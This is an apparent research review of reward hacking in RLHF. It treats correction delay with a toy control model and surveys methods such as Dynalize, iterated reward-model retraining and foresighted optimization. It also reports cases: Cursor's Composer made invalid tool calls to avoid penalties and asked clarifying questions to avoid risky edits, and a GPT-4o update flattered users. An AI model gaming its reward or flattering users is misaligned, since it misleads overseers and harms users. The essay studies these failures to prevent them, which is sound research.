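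Li and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to be helpful while keeping a safety score above a limit. They chose large steps to make the plain method unstable. The optimistic version met the limit and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety. But the scores came from the same reward and safety models used in training, so they don't show that people would have preferred its answers.

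One step of extrapolation is not enough if the gradients themselves arrive late. Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025), in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, studied a two-player game in which both players see gradients m steps late and give the latest one n times its normal weight as a forecast. The distance from the solution grows at a rate proportional to

m − n + ½

With no delay, a weight of n = 1 makes the rate negative, so the players converge. With a delay of one step, the same update diverges. For a delay of m steps, a weight of n = m + 1 restores convergence, but the convergence guarantee requires a learning rate (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 times smaller than without delay, which is 66 times smaller for a delay of ten steps.

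Forecasting further ahead reduces the effect of delay on step size. *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction* (Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu, 2026) reports experiments in which the best step size for a delay of m shrank in proportion to 1/m^1.5 with the ordinary forecast, but only in proportion to 1/m when the players forecast about half a delay further. These results assume a known, fixed delay and a very simple game.

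### A toy model of a penalized exploit

The following toy model is an invented illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a training run. An exploit appears in a share s of a policy's answers and earns a reward advantage a. The penalty weight λ rises while s is above a tolerated share s₀. Training raises the exploit's log-odds, ℓ = ln(s/(1 − s)), in proportion to the advantage minus the penalty, and the penalty takes effect after a delay τ:

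dℓ/dt = η·(a − λ(t − τ))

dλ/dt = κ·(s − s₀)

The constants η and κ set how fast the policy and the penalty change. At the balance point, λ = a and s = s₀. For small deviations x of the log-odds from this point, the two equations combine into

d²x/dt² = −c·x(t − τ), where c = η·κ·s₀·(1 − s₀)

With c = 0.0004 per update squared and no delay, x oscillates with constant amplitude at √c = 0.02 radians per update, or one cycle every 314 updates. The policy accumulates the effect of the penalty, and the penalty accumulates the excess exploitation. Each accumulation adds a lag of a quarter of a cycle, so together they leave no phase margin.

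Any delay then makes the swings grow. For a short delay, x(t − τ) is about x − τ·(dx/dt), and the equation becomes

d²x/dt² = cτ·(dx/dt) − c·x

The first term on the right acts as negative friction, so the swings grow. With a delay of 20 updates, they grow at a rate of cτ/2 = 0.004 per update, which doubles them about every 173 updates. In the exact solution, they double slightly more slowly, every 191 updates. Lowering the gain would stop the swings from growing in the shower example, but here it only slows their growth.

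Adding a proportional term to the penalty, equal to k times the current excess s − s₀, fixes this. The equation then gains a term −b·(dx/dt), delayed by τ, where b = η·k·s₀·(1 − s₀). With b = 0.03, the crossover frequency is 0.0324 radians per update and the phase margin is 1.18 radians (68 degrees). The delay margin is therefore 1.18/0.0324, or about 36 updates.

| Penalty rule | Delay in updates | Swings in the exploit's log-odds |
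|---|---|---|
| Integral, c = 0.0004 | 0 | Constant size, period 314 updates |
| Integral, c = 0.0004 | 20 | Double every 191 updates |
| Integral, c = 0.0001 | 20 | Double every 710 updates |
| Integral, c = 0.0004, and proportional, b = 0.03 | 20 | Halve every 32 updates |
| Integral, c = 0.0004, and proportional, b = 0.03 | 36 | Nearly constant size, period 194 updates |

The proportional term can also be too strong. With a delay of 20 updates, b has to be between about 0.0085 and 0.075. If c stays at 0.0004, no value of b raises the delay margin above about 37 updates, so a longer delay also requires a weaker integral term.

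Real training usually has some friction, because developers penalize a policy for drifting away from its starting model. In the toy model, this adds a term −f·(dx/dt), and the swings die out if f is greater than about cτ. The same comparison explains a small example from Li and colleagues, in which a policy chooses between two answers and may give the better-rewarded but unsafe one at most 30% of the time. The penalty on drift supplies friction of 0.03 per step. Updating the policy and the penalty that enforces this limit simultaneously is equivalent to a delay of one step. Since c is about 0.076, cτ is greater than the friction, and the plain updates fail to settle.

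Large swings, unlike small ones, are asymmetric. If the tolerated share is 10%, the exploit's share can exceed it by up to 90 percentage points but fall below it by at most 10. The penalty can therefore rise up to nine times as fast as it falls, so a short period of heavy exploitation can leave the penalty too high for a long time.

### Penalties written during training

In the toy model, the behaviour to penalize is known from the start. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, a method that finds exploits and writes penalties for them during training. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the policy's recent responses and their reward-model scores. It looks for recurring flaws in the high-scoring responses and describes them as rules that a judge can check.

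A proposed penalty needs evidence from responses to at least two different prompts, and each check adds at most one. A second pass rejects proposals that overlap with active penalties, a safeguard against the repeat orders of the beer game. A smaller language model then judges every response, and the policy trains on

reward = reward-model score − 0.5 · (number of penalties triggered)

The program removes a penalty after a training step in which no response triggers it. The program runs *asynchronously*, so training continues with the old penalties until the new set is ready.

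Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on two tasks, writing replies to patients in clinical counselling and writing short stories. They measured quality with held-out benchmarks, using MindEval (scored from 1 to 6) for counselling and EQ-Bench (scored from 0 to 100) for stories.

| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
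|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without the penalties, the reward-model score kept rising while quality fell. Quality peaked higher and fell less afterwards when the penalties were added. GLM 5.2 also graded the benchmarks, so its grades could have favoured its own penalties, but two other models graded the counselling conversations and found gaps at least as large as those GLM 5.2 found.

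The exploits were mostly habits of style. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic". With Dynalize, the "Okay" habit grew the same way until an explicit penalty for it took effect.

In counselling, the method found 20 habits. The most common included telling patients what they had realized before the patients said it themselves, asking several questions at once, and opening with conversational filler. These became much rarer but never disappeared, and their penalties stayed in force until the end. Less common habits, such as excessive dashes and reassurance that an exercise wouldn't be a burden, vanished within a few steps, and the program removed their penalties.

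The penalty against excessive length, one of the 15 story penalties, entered at step 25, lapsed, and returned at step 45. A correction withdrawn too early would look like this, but a single return isn't evidence of a cycle. The removal rule makes early withdrawal fairly unlikely, because each step produces 512 responses and a habit that occurs in 1% of responses has a 0.6% chance of going unseen in a given step.

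The fixed weight may also help prevent swings. A Lagrange multiplier keeps growing while an exploit persists, which is the second accumulation in the toy model. A Dynalize penalty stays at 0.5, so it can't build up this way even if it arrives late. But if a habit adds more than 0.5 to the reward model's score, a single penalty won't fully offset the gain.

Much of the correction delay comes before any penalty exists. A habit in 1% of responses has about a 4% chance per check of appearing under at least two of the 16 sampled prompts, while one in 10% of responses has an 84% chance. The proposer's working time and the policy's lag then add to the delay, and the training data can be up to eight steps old. Each check adds at most one penalty, so penalizing 20 new habits would take at least 100 steps, even if the proposer recognized them all at once.

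### Retraining the reward model on its own mistakes

A list of exploits with examples also seems to give a developer what they need to repair the reward model itself. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling. They paired high-scoring replies that triggered no penalties with replies to the same prompts that triggered at least one, and labelled the penalty-free reply as better. They added the resulting 15,000 or so comparisons to the original set of roughly 30,000 and trained a new reward model.

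The quality of a fresh policy trained on the new model rose and then fell in the same way, while its reward-model score kept climbing. On the ordinary test set, the old reward model was 78.5% accurate and the new one 78.6%, so that test did not indicate how either would perform under optimization.

Dynalize found 15 exploits of the new reward model. Going by Baldo and colleagues' descriptions, roughly half resemble earlier exploits, including asking several questions at once, so the researchers may overstate the change when they call the new exploits mostly different. But at least one, giving extremely short replies such as a bare "Night." to end a conversation, is nearly the opposite of the padding that many of the original penalties concerned. The repair may have taught the reward model to favour brevity too much. Delay would not explain this overcorrection, because the researchers retrained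 the reward model once and then started a new run.

Letting the policy hold longer conversations didn't prevent reward hacking either. In another experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, so the reward model could detect phrases repeated from earlier replies. Quality still fell without penalties and stayed high with them, and some of the 13 exploits had appeared before.

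In all these experiments, Baldo and colleagues kept the check interval at five steps and the penalty weight at 0.5. The results therefore show that prompt, moderate corrections are better than none, but not how strength and delay interact. A direct test would repeat the counselling run with checks every 5, 20 and 40 steps, using penalty weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 at each interval. If delay-induced instability matters here, the heaviest penalty should work well when checks are frequent but cause the most relapses or opposite faults when they are infrequent.

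## When the reward model and the policy learn at different speeds

Dynalize adds penalties to a reward model that otherwise stays fixed. Many developers instead retrain the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, so the reward model and the policy adapt to each other. Whether the corrections settle, oscillate or arrive too late depends partly on which one learns faster.

### When one learner is much faster

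Suppose that two learners, x and y, depend on each other, and x learns far faster. While x settles, y barely moves. The pair can therefore be analysed in turn: find where x settles for each fixed value of y, then study y as if x were always there. Vivek Borkar's 1997 theorem on *two-timescale* learning makes this exact. Let a_n be the size of the fast learner's step number n, and b_n the size of the slow learner's. Borkar requires

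Σ a_n = Σ b_n = ∞, Σ (a_n² + b_n²) < ∞, and b_n / a_n → 0

The infinite sums let both learners move as far as they need to, the finite sum of squares makes random noise average out, and the vanishing ratio separates their speeds. For example, a_n = n^(−0.6) and b_n = 1/n meet these conditions. The slow learner's steps are then 16% as large as the fast learner's at step 100, and 2.5% as large at step 10,000.

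The pair then converges with probability one if both learners stay bounded, x settles at a single point for every fixed y, and y settles when x is always at that point. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the final point is good. It also doesn't cover the plain penalty rule in the toy model of a penalized exploit. If the policy is held fixed above the tolerated share, the penalty weight grows forever instead of settling, however fast it updates.

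Real training runs rarely shrink their steps in this way. Shrinking steps eventually make any fixed delay harmless, because stability depends on gain times delay, but a run of a few thousand updates at a nearly constant learning rate doesn't have this protection. For constant speeds, the earlier result on running averages gives a rough guide. If the reward model follows the policy with average lag T and the policy corrects its errors at rate k, then in that simple model the error doesn't overshoot as long as kT is at most 1/4, which means the reward model is at least four times as fast as the policy.

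When the reward model learns faster, the policy always trains on scores that fit its current behaviour, but when the policy learns faster, training gets all the useful improvement it can from each version of the proxy before the next one arrives. The invented exploit starts in 0.1% of outputs, doubles every 50 updates and levels off at 80%, reaching 72% after about 640 updates. If the team retrains the reward model every 100 updates, the exploit has reached only 0.4% by the first retraining. But 1,000 comparisons, each between two answers, would then contain about eight answers with the exploit, so the reward model might learn little about it.

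### Overshooting the right length

Another invented example shows how much the relative speed can matter. Suppose people like answers best when they are 100 words longer than the starting policy's. The reward model is very simple and learns only from the latest comparisons what one more word is worth at the current length. If answers are now y words longer than at the start, one more word is worth c·(100 − y) points. A penalty on drift costs the policy (p/2)·z² points for answers z words longer than at the start. The best z for the policy is then c·(100 − y)/p, so if the policy trains to completion in each round,

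new length = R · (100 − old length), where R = c/p

The table gives the extra words per answer. In the last column, the team retrains the reward model each time the policy has moved a fifth of the way to its new optimum.

| Round | Trained to completion, R = 0.5 | Trained to completion, R = 1.5 | A fifth of the way, R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 150 | 30 |
| 2 | 25 | −75 | 45 |
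| 3 | 38 | 263 | 53 |
| 4 | 31 | −244 | 56 |
| 5 | 34 | 516 | 58 |
| Balance point | 33 | 60 | 60 |

Weakening the drift penalty raises R, which moves the balance point closer to the 100 words people want. But once R exceeds 1, a policy that trains to completion overshoots more every round. Real answers can't have negative length, so the swings would eventually stop growing and become a limit cycle. A slower policy with the same reward model and penalty approaches the balance point smoothly.

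Delay can destabilize the loop only when the policy responds strongly to its reward model. If R is below 1, the loop gain is below one at every frequency, so comparisons from earlier rounds only slow convergence. If R is 1.5 and the policy moves a fifth of the way each time, the loop stays stable with comparisons up to eight rounds old, but the swings grow when the comparisons are nine rounds old.

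### How strongly the data respond

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form of this condition. It studies predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response is to repeatedly retrain the model on the new data.

Let ε measure how strongly the data respond, so that moving the model's parameters by one unit moves the distribution of the data by at most ε units. Let γ be the minimum curvature of the loss (the error that training minimizes), and let β limit how fast the slope of the loss can change. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

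ε < γ/β

Each round multiplies the distance from that point by at most εβ/γ. For a squared error, β and γ are equal, so the limit is ε = 1. Starting at a distance of 8, the worst cases on either side of the limit are:

- ε = 0.5: 8, 4, 2, 1, …
- ε = 1.5: 8, 12, 18, 27, …

Above the limit, retraining can fail but doesn't have to. In the length example, R plays the part of εβ/γ.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, works out a case in which the outcome is a fixed signal plus b times the current prediction. Retraining then gives

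new prediction = (signal + b · old prediction) / (1 + δ)

where δ is the strength of a penalty on large predictions. It converges only if the size of b is below 1 + δ. With a signal of 1, b = 1.5 and no penalty, the predictions run away: 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75. With δ = 1, they approach 2. If b is negative, the predictions alternate around the stable point, as the answer lengths did.

Hardt also shows how to estimate b from three successive versions of a model. Without a penalty, b is the latest change divided by the change before it. For example, the lengths 0, 150 and −75 give −225/150 = −1.5. The minus sign indicates overshooting, and a size above 1 means the swings are growing. A team could apply this to any measured behavior of its policy after three rounds, although noise would make the estimate rough and the response might change between rounds.

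These proofs assume a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, which large neural networks don't have. The response can also be abrupt. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower, so the retrained prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A policy trained to completion without a drift penalty responds almost as abruptly, because a tiny change in scores can change which answer scores highest. A drift penalty makes the response more gradual. If the penalty has weight p, raising one answer's score by Δ multiplies that answer's odds against another by e^(Δ/p) once training is complete. For Δ = 0.1, the factor is 2.7 with p = 0.1 and about 22,000 with p = 0.01.

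### Four rounds of retraining

Repeatedly retraining a reward model has worked fairly well in experiments, provided the policy starts afresh each time. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, a language model with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with seven billion parameters chose between them in place of human raters. A proxy with only 70 million parameters learned from these choices. The policy then trained on the proxy for 6,000 steps, long enough to exploit it heavily.

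In the most successful version, each round trained its proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from its original version. The gap between the proxy's scores and the large model's narrowed from round to round. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had drifted far enough from its starting point, but by the fourth it stayed positive at that distance.

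The length example suggests why keeping old comparisons helps. After two rounds, the reward model's training data includes answers that are too short and answers that are too long. If the model can fit a curve, it can place the ideal length between them instead of always rewarding longer answers or always rewarding shorter ones. Restarting the policy also helps, because it keeps the effects of earlier mistakes from accumulating in the policy.

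When each round continued from the previous round's policy, early damage lasted. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. With the same method of choosing comparisons, policies that restarted each round improved every time. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy's loss of entropy. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy sometimes gives, so even a well-repaired reward model has little effect if the policy almost never gives good answers. Starting from a blend of old and new policies worked better on average but didn't fix the worst runs.

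This harm differs from delay-induced oscillation because a badly overoptimized policy may no longer respond to a late correction, whereas adjusting a shower tap late still changes the water temperature.

### Shorter rounds and sudden collapse

Retraining more often seems to help. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, compared three schedules for a policy with nine billion parameters, using a larger model to simulate human choices. One trained the reward model once, another retrained it every 25,600 choices, and a third updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64. The researchers note that periodic retraining helps more as the period shrinks, but training new models from scratch then takes more computation. Their best method used the third schedule and needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the one-off method with 200,000.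 Some of that gain came from asking about the pairs of answers on which the reward model was least certain.

Earlier methods that relied on frequent updates improved for a while and then suddenly got much worse. Lowering the learning rate postponed the collapse but reduced performance. To remedy this, Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to every training signal, which slightly reinforces all sampled answers.

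Delay probably did not cause this collapse. The reward model was never more than one batch behind, and a low enough learning rate should prevent a delay-induced oscillation. A collapse that only comes later at a lower learning rate looks more like damage that builds up with the amount of training.

### Rising and falling without a delay

Performance can fall and rise again after successive repairs for reasons other than overcorrection. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) compared repair methods in four simulated tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin, controlling self-driving cars and watering tomatoes in a small grid. Each task had a hand-written reward with a known flaw. In the traffic task, the reward was the average speed of all vehicles, and the self-driving cars learned to block the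 on-ramp so that highway traffic never had to slow down. The researchers generated preferences from the true reward and ran every method with three random seeds.

One method, online RLHF, learned a new reward from comparisons instead of using the hand-written one. Its true performance fell after some batches of comparisons and recovered after later ones. Yet no corrections from earlier rounds were still pending, because in every round the program fitted a new reward model to all the comparisons so far and retrained the policy from its usual starting point.

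The researchers traced the problem in the tomato task to an error in the reward model. After 1,800 comparisons, it had learned that visiting more tomatoes is better, so it rewarded every visit, although the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. The policy then stayed at one tomato. More comparisons could correct this error, but a slightly different reward model could also introduce a new one. Shortening the correction delay would not address the cause of such swings.

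Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) keeps the hand-written reward and learns a correction to add to it. It compares behaviour from the policy trained on the repaired reward with behaviour from a reference policy, which may be mediocre. PBRR keeps the correction close to zero for both behaviours in a pair if the original reward ranked them correctly. If the ranking was wrong, it tends to lower the score of the worse behaviour rather than raise the score of the better one.

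PBRR was much more stable than the alternatives in the pandemic, traffic and tomato tasks. After the first batch of comparisons, no alternative outperformed it in any task. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the restrictions on what the correction could change, performance became less stable and worse in all four tasks. The restrictions therefore improved stability and performance even though they didn't make corrections happen sooner. In the insulin task, however, the policy still got worse if it trained on the repaired reward for long enough.

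### A reward model updated at every step

In *COOPER*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared a fixed reward model with one that learns at every step. They trained small language models to solve mathematics problems, and the reward model judged each solution against a reference answer. With the fixed reward model, the scores jumped to nearly 1 around step 120, while accuracy on the MATH500 test collapsed. The accuracy of the policy based on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 55% before training to 30% at the end. With the co-trained reward model, the scores stayed around 0.5 and accuracy rose to 58%.

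The updates relied on a simple rule-based answer checker. The answers it accepts are correct 96% of the time, but it rejects more than a third of correct answers because it can't parse their format. Each step trained the reward model to score an accepted answer above a version that another language model had altered to make it wrong. The reward model's accuracy on a separate test hardly changed during training, so the updates seem to have blocked exploits without making the reward model more accurate in general.

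Much of the improvement came from the checker. A policy trained directly on the checker's verdicts also reached 58% on MATH500, and it averaged only half a point less than the co-trained version over five tests. The experiment shows that updating the reward model promptly from a reliable source can prevent a collapse. It doesn't show how long those updates could be delayed without a collapse, because Hong and colleagues compared only a fixed reward model with one updated at every step.

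*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that is just as fast but uses no outside source during training, called Self-supervised reward model improvement via Value-Anchored On-policy feEdback (SAVE). The reward model predicts an average score for each prompt, then treats answers it scores clearly above this average as good examples and answers clearly below it as bad ones. The reward model's average accuracy on six tests rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and policies trained with the improved model also did better.

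Such updates can apparently make a mostly correct reward model more accurate. But if the model consistently overrates an exploit, the method labels the exploit as a good example and raises its score further.

### Settling on the wrong point

Retraining can be stable and still settle on a prediction that doesn't minimize error. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a biased coin, and the coin's bias shifts toward the prediction. If the natural bias and the strength of the feedback are both 0.2, retraining from zero gives predictions of 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, which soon settle at 0.25. The error would be smallest at 0.33, because a larger prediction makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. Retraining never reaches 0.33 because each round ignores the model's effect on the data.

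Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, find the same omission in repeated RLHF. A change in the policy affects its reward in two ways. It changes which answers the policy gives, and it also changes the data that retrain the reward model, and thus the scores of future answers. The full gradient is the sum of an ordinary policy gradient for the direct effect and a *parameter-steering* term for the effect through retraining. Ordinary training leaves out the steering term. Including it amounts to training on an effective reward

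r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y)

Here r(x, y) is the present score of answer y to prompt x. The answer's *influence*, I(x, y), is how the reward model's parameters would shift if this answer counted slightly more in the retraining data. The vector ḡ is the direction in which changing those parameters would raise the policy's average score fastest. The product of I(x, y) and ḡ is therefore the answer's effect on future scores.

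If the labels are accurate, retraining lowers the scores of overrated answers and raises those of underrated ones. In a simplified version, foresighted training adds to the present score a term proportional to the true value minus that score. With a constant of 0.5, an answer that scores 8 but is worth 5 has an effective reward of 6.5, while one that scores 6 but is worth 8 has an effective reward of 7. Ordinary training favours the overrated answer, and foresighted training favours the better one. But if an answer fools the raters too, foresighted training would raise its effective reward as well.

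Without the steering term, training can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call *alignment collapse*. The policy concentrates on answers that the reward model overrates, these answers dominate the next round of data, and retraining reinforces the errors. This can happen even when the labels are correct. In small simulations, the researchers found collapse especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preference. Such a model presumably can't correct its error in one place without creating another elsewhere.

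In the main simulation, the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space with a single peak in true value. Each round added five samples, and the reward model trained on only the 50 most recent. The ordinary policy approached the peak and then drifted away, while the foresighted policy reached it.

### Foresight in a language model

Computing the full steering term takes too much computation for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues tested two approximations, which they call *foresighted policy optimization*. The policy, based on Llama-3.2-1B, wrote eight answers to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with or without the correction. A fixed copy of the same model supplied the preferences in place of people. After 500 rounds, another language model compared the resulting policies on 817 questions that test truthfulness.

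One version, which calculated the correction from the true preferences, won 63% of its comparisons with ordinary training, excluding ties. But ordinary training selected answers without access to those preferences, so the extra information may account for much of the gain.

The other version needs no such access. It estimates how overrated an answer is from the reward model's latest change. If retraining has just lowered the answer's score relative to an alternative, the correction lowers it further. Like derivative action and the optimistic updates of a penalty weight, this method uses the latest change as a forecast. Of the 817 comparisons, 374 were ties. The method won 55% of the rest, or 52.5% of all comparisons if each tie counts as half a win. A gain that small is only weak evidence that the method would help in practice.

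### Telling swings from a bad resting point

Delay theory can explain why repairs to a reward model oscillate, but not why they settle in the wrong place. Suppose in the length example the raters like an extra 100 words but users are best served by 20. With R = 1.5, a slow policy still settles smoothly at 60. Retraining the reward model twice as often would make the approach smoother, but the policy would still settle at 60.

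When the reward model and the policy stop changing, it is easy to mistake a poor result for success. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a small example in which PBRR stops at a policy that beats the reference policy but isn't the best available. The original reward already ranks these two policies correctly, so further comparisons between them don't lead PBRR to change anything. Under strong assumptions, they prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but the reference policy may not be very good.

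A team could tell the two problems apart by repeating a few rounds from the same saved policy with a shorter retraining interval. If delay causes the swings, they should become smaller and faster. If the policy returns to the same poor behaviour, the team needs either different information, such as comparisons with answers the policy would not produce by itself, or a reward model that can represent what the raters already know.

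## How long corrections take in practice, and when training can wait

How often a team can retrain depends on how long each stage of a correction takes. Someone has to notice that the policy has gone wrong, work out why, collect new judgements, change the proxy, train the policy on it and release the result. Developers have published times for some of these stages, mostly the automated ones.

### From a week to a few hours

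*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic retrained its reward model and policy about once a week. Crowdworkers talked to the latest models and chose between pairs of replies, and after each retraining they talked to the new policy. They rated the resulting models well above models trained on a fixed dataset. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), the first reward model learns from the weak answers of an early policy, so its scores become less reliable as the answers improve. Repeating the cycle helps with this, but it is expensive and slow.

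Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has cut the cycle to hours by using its customers' reactions instead of paid raters. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores -0.25, and making no suggestion scores 0. A suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. To make the model more cautious, the team would only have to edit two numbers, whereas a team with a learned reward model would first have to collect comparisons.

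Cursor's training cycle for its coding agent, Composer, takes about five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users react within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor turns these reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. The researchers expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, because users may then return only every few hours.

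Composer found at least two exploits. The training program originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The team noticed this through monitoring and adjusted the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't say how long either exploit lasted, so five hours is only the minimum correction delay.

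Noticing a problem can take much longer than that. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2026 the company accidentally shortened the time GPT-5.2 spends thinking at its "Extended" setting, and restored it 25 days later. Changing a setting is quick, so most of that time presumably passed before anyone noticed or confirmed the mistake. Detection was faster in June 2025, when automated monitoring found a rise in content flags from a new version of o4-mini. OpenAI withdrew that version less than a week after releasing it.

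### From flattery to coldness

The best-documented correction of a flawed reward is OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The release began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please users by flattering them, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

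In a preliminary diagnosis published five days after the problem became clear, OpenAI attributed it to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A trial with a small number of users had gone well before the release, but such trials also count thumbs-up ratings, so the test probably shared the new reward's bias. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. The company therefore already had a warning when it released the model, but was slow to act on it.

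GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, and users complained that it was cold. The table combines entries from the model notes and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

| Date | Change | Apparent direction |
|---|---|---|
| April 25, 2025 | GPT-4o update fully released | More flattering |
| April 29 | Previous GPT-4o restored | Less flattering |
| August 7 | GPT-5 becomes the default | Cooler |
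| August 12 | GPT-4o returns to the menu for all paying users | More choice |
| August 15 | GPT-5 revised after users call it too reserved | Warmer |
| November 12 | GPT-5.1 released with more style options | Warmer, more choice |
| December 19 | Separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emojis | More choice |
| January 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more conversational | Warmer |
| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more measured | Cooler |

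OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT three days after the last of these changes, but it kept adjusting ChatGPT's tone. 9to5Mac describes GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March, as an attempt to fix ChatGPT's "cringe" tone. Later updates dealt more with length and layout. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant less wordy in May, and the notes on GPT-6's October release in ChatGPT cover visual and interactive answers.

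### Overshoot, a new target or different tastes

The swing from flattery to coldness could be a delayed overcorrection. OpenAI restored the old model, which solved the immediate problem within a day or so. It also promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to refine its training techniques and standing instructions to steer models away from sycophancy, but the public didn't experience the effect of any new training methods on GPT-5 until 100 days later. If OpenAI made those changes too strong because it couldn't yet see their full effect on users, it made the same kind of mistake as a beer game player who orders too much while earlier orders are still on their way.

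However, OpenAI's explanation of the August change doesn't mention such a link. It also distinguishes warmth, meaning small acknowledgements such as "Good question", from sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery. In OpenAI's internal tests, the warmer GPT-5 was no more sycophantic than the original. If that is right, the August change did not reverse the April correction. GPT-5's coldness may have been a side effect of the work against sycophancy, or unrelated to it. But OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy in April, and outsiders can't check how good its later tests were.

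The target may also have changed. OpenAI described GPT-5's default style at launch as clear and neutral, and offered four other personalities, including a warm one called "Listener". So some of the coolness was probably intentional, and the company changed its mind when customers objected.

Differences in users' tastes could produce the same sequence without any delay. Suppose half the users want a warmth of 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, half want a 7, and only dissatisfied users complain. If the model is at 3, everyone who complains wants more warmth, and if it is at 7, everyone who complains wants less. A team that follows the complaints will keep switching between 3 and 7, and reacting faster will make it switch more often.

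This explanation fits the evidence best. OpenAI wrote that a single default can't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reports that the warmer GPT-5 also met a backlash. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI to rollout a friendlier ChatGPT-5 personality with subtle phrases* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the real solution was to let users customize the style. Customization helps if tastes differ, but it doesn't address a delay. Still, OpenAI kept changing the default after introducing the settings.

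Emojis are a simpler example because they are easy to count. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would use more emojis, and two months later it announced that the model used fewer. In December, it added a setting for emoji use. Nobody has published a record of emoji use or warmth over time, and there have been too few reversals to compare their period with the correction delay.

### Counting the delay in updates

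Developers can pause a training run while they work out the next correction, which a pilot can't do with an aircraft in flight. This is the strongest reason to doubt that delay is as dangerous for proxy correction as it is for flying. Beren Millidge makes this argument in the February 2025 essay about steering a rocket to Mars, and adds that the pause can last as long as needed. He expects that a mostly aligned system wouldn't resist being paused. He also argues that rounds of self-improvement that take weeks or months would give people time to check each one, even without pauses.

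A policy's parameters change only when the training program updates them, so for stability, the correction delay should be measured in updates rather than hours. The size of those updates also matters. Composer's five-hour cycle helps mainly because the model changes little before fresh data arrive. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from older versions would increase the risk of over-optimizing. A team that made equally small changes once a week would have an equally stable loop but would improve the model far more slowly.

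Suppose a team notices the invented exploit, which doubles every 50 updates, when it appears in 1% of outputs. The run makes 100 updates a week, and the team needs two weeks to prepare a repair. If training continues, the exploit would double four times before the new proxy is ready, reaching 16% of outputs, or about 13% if its growth slows towards the 80% ceiling assumed earlier. If the team pauses training, the exploit stays at 1%. The policy still needs some updates to respond to the new proxy, say 36, but pausing reduces the delay between noticing the exploit and the repair taking effect from 236 updates to 36.

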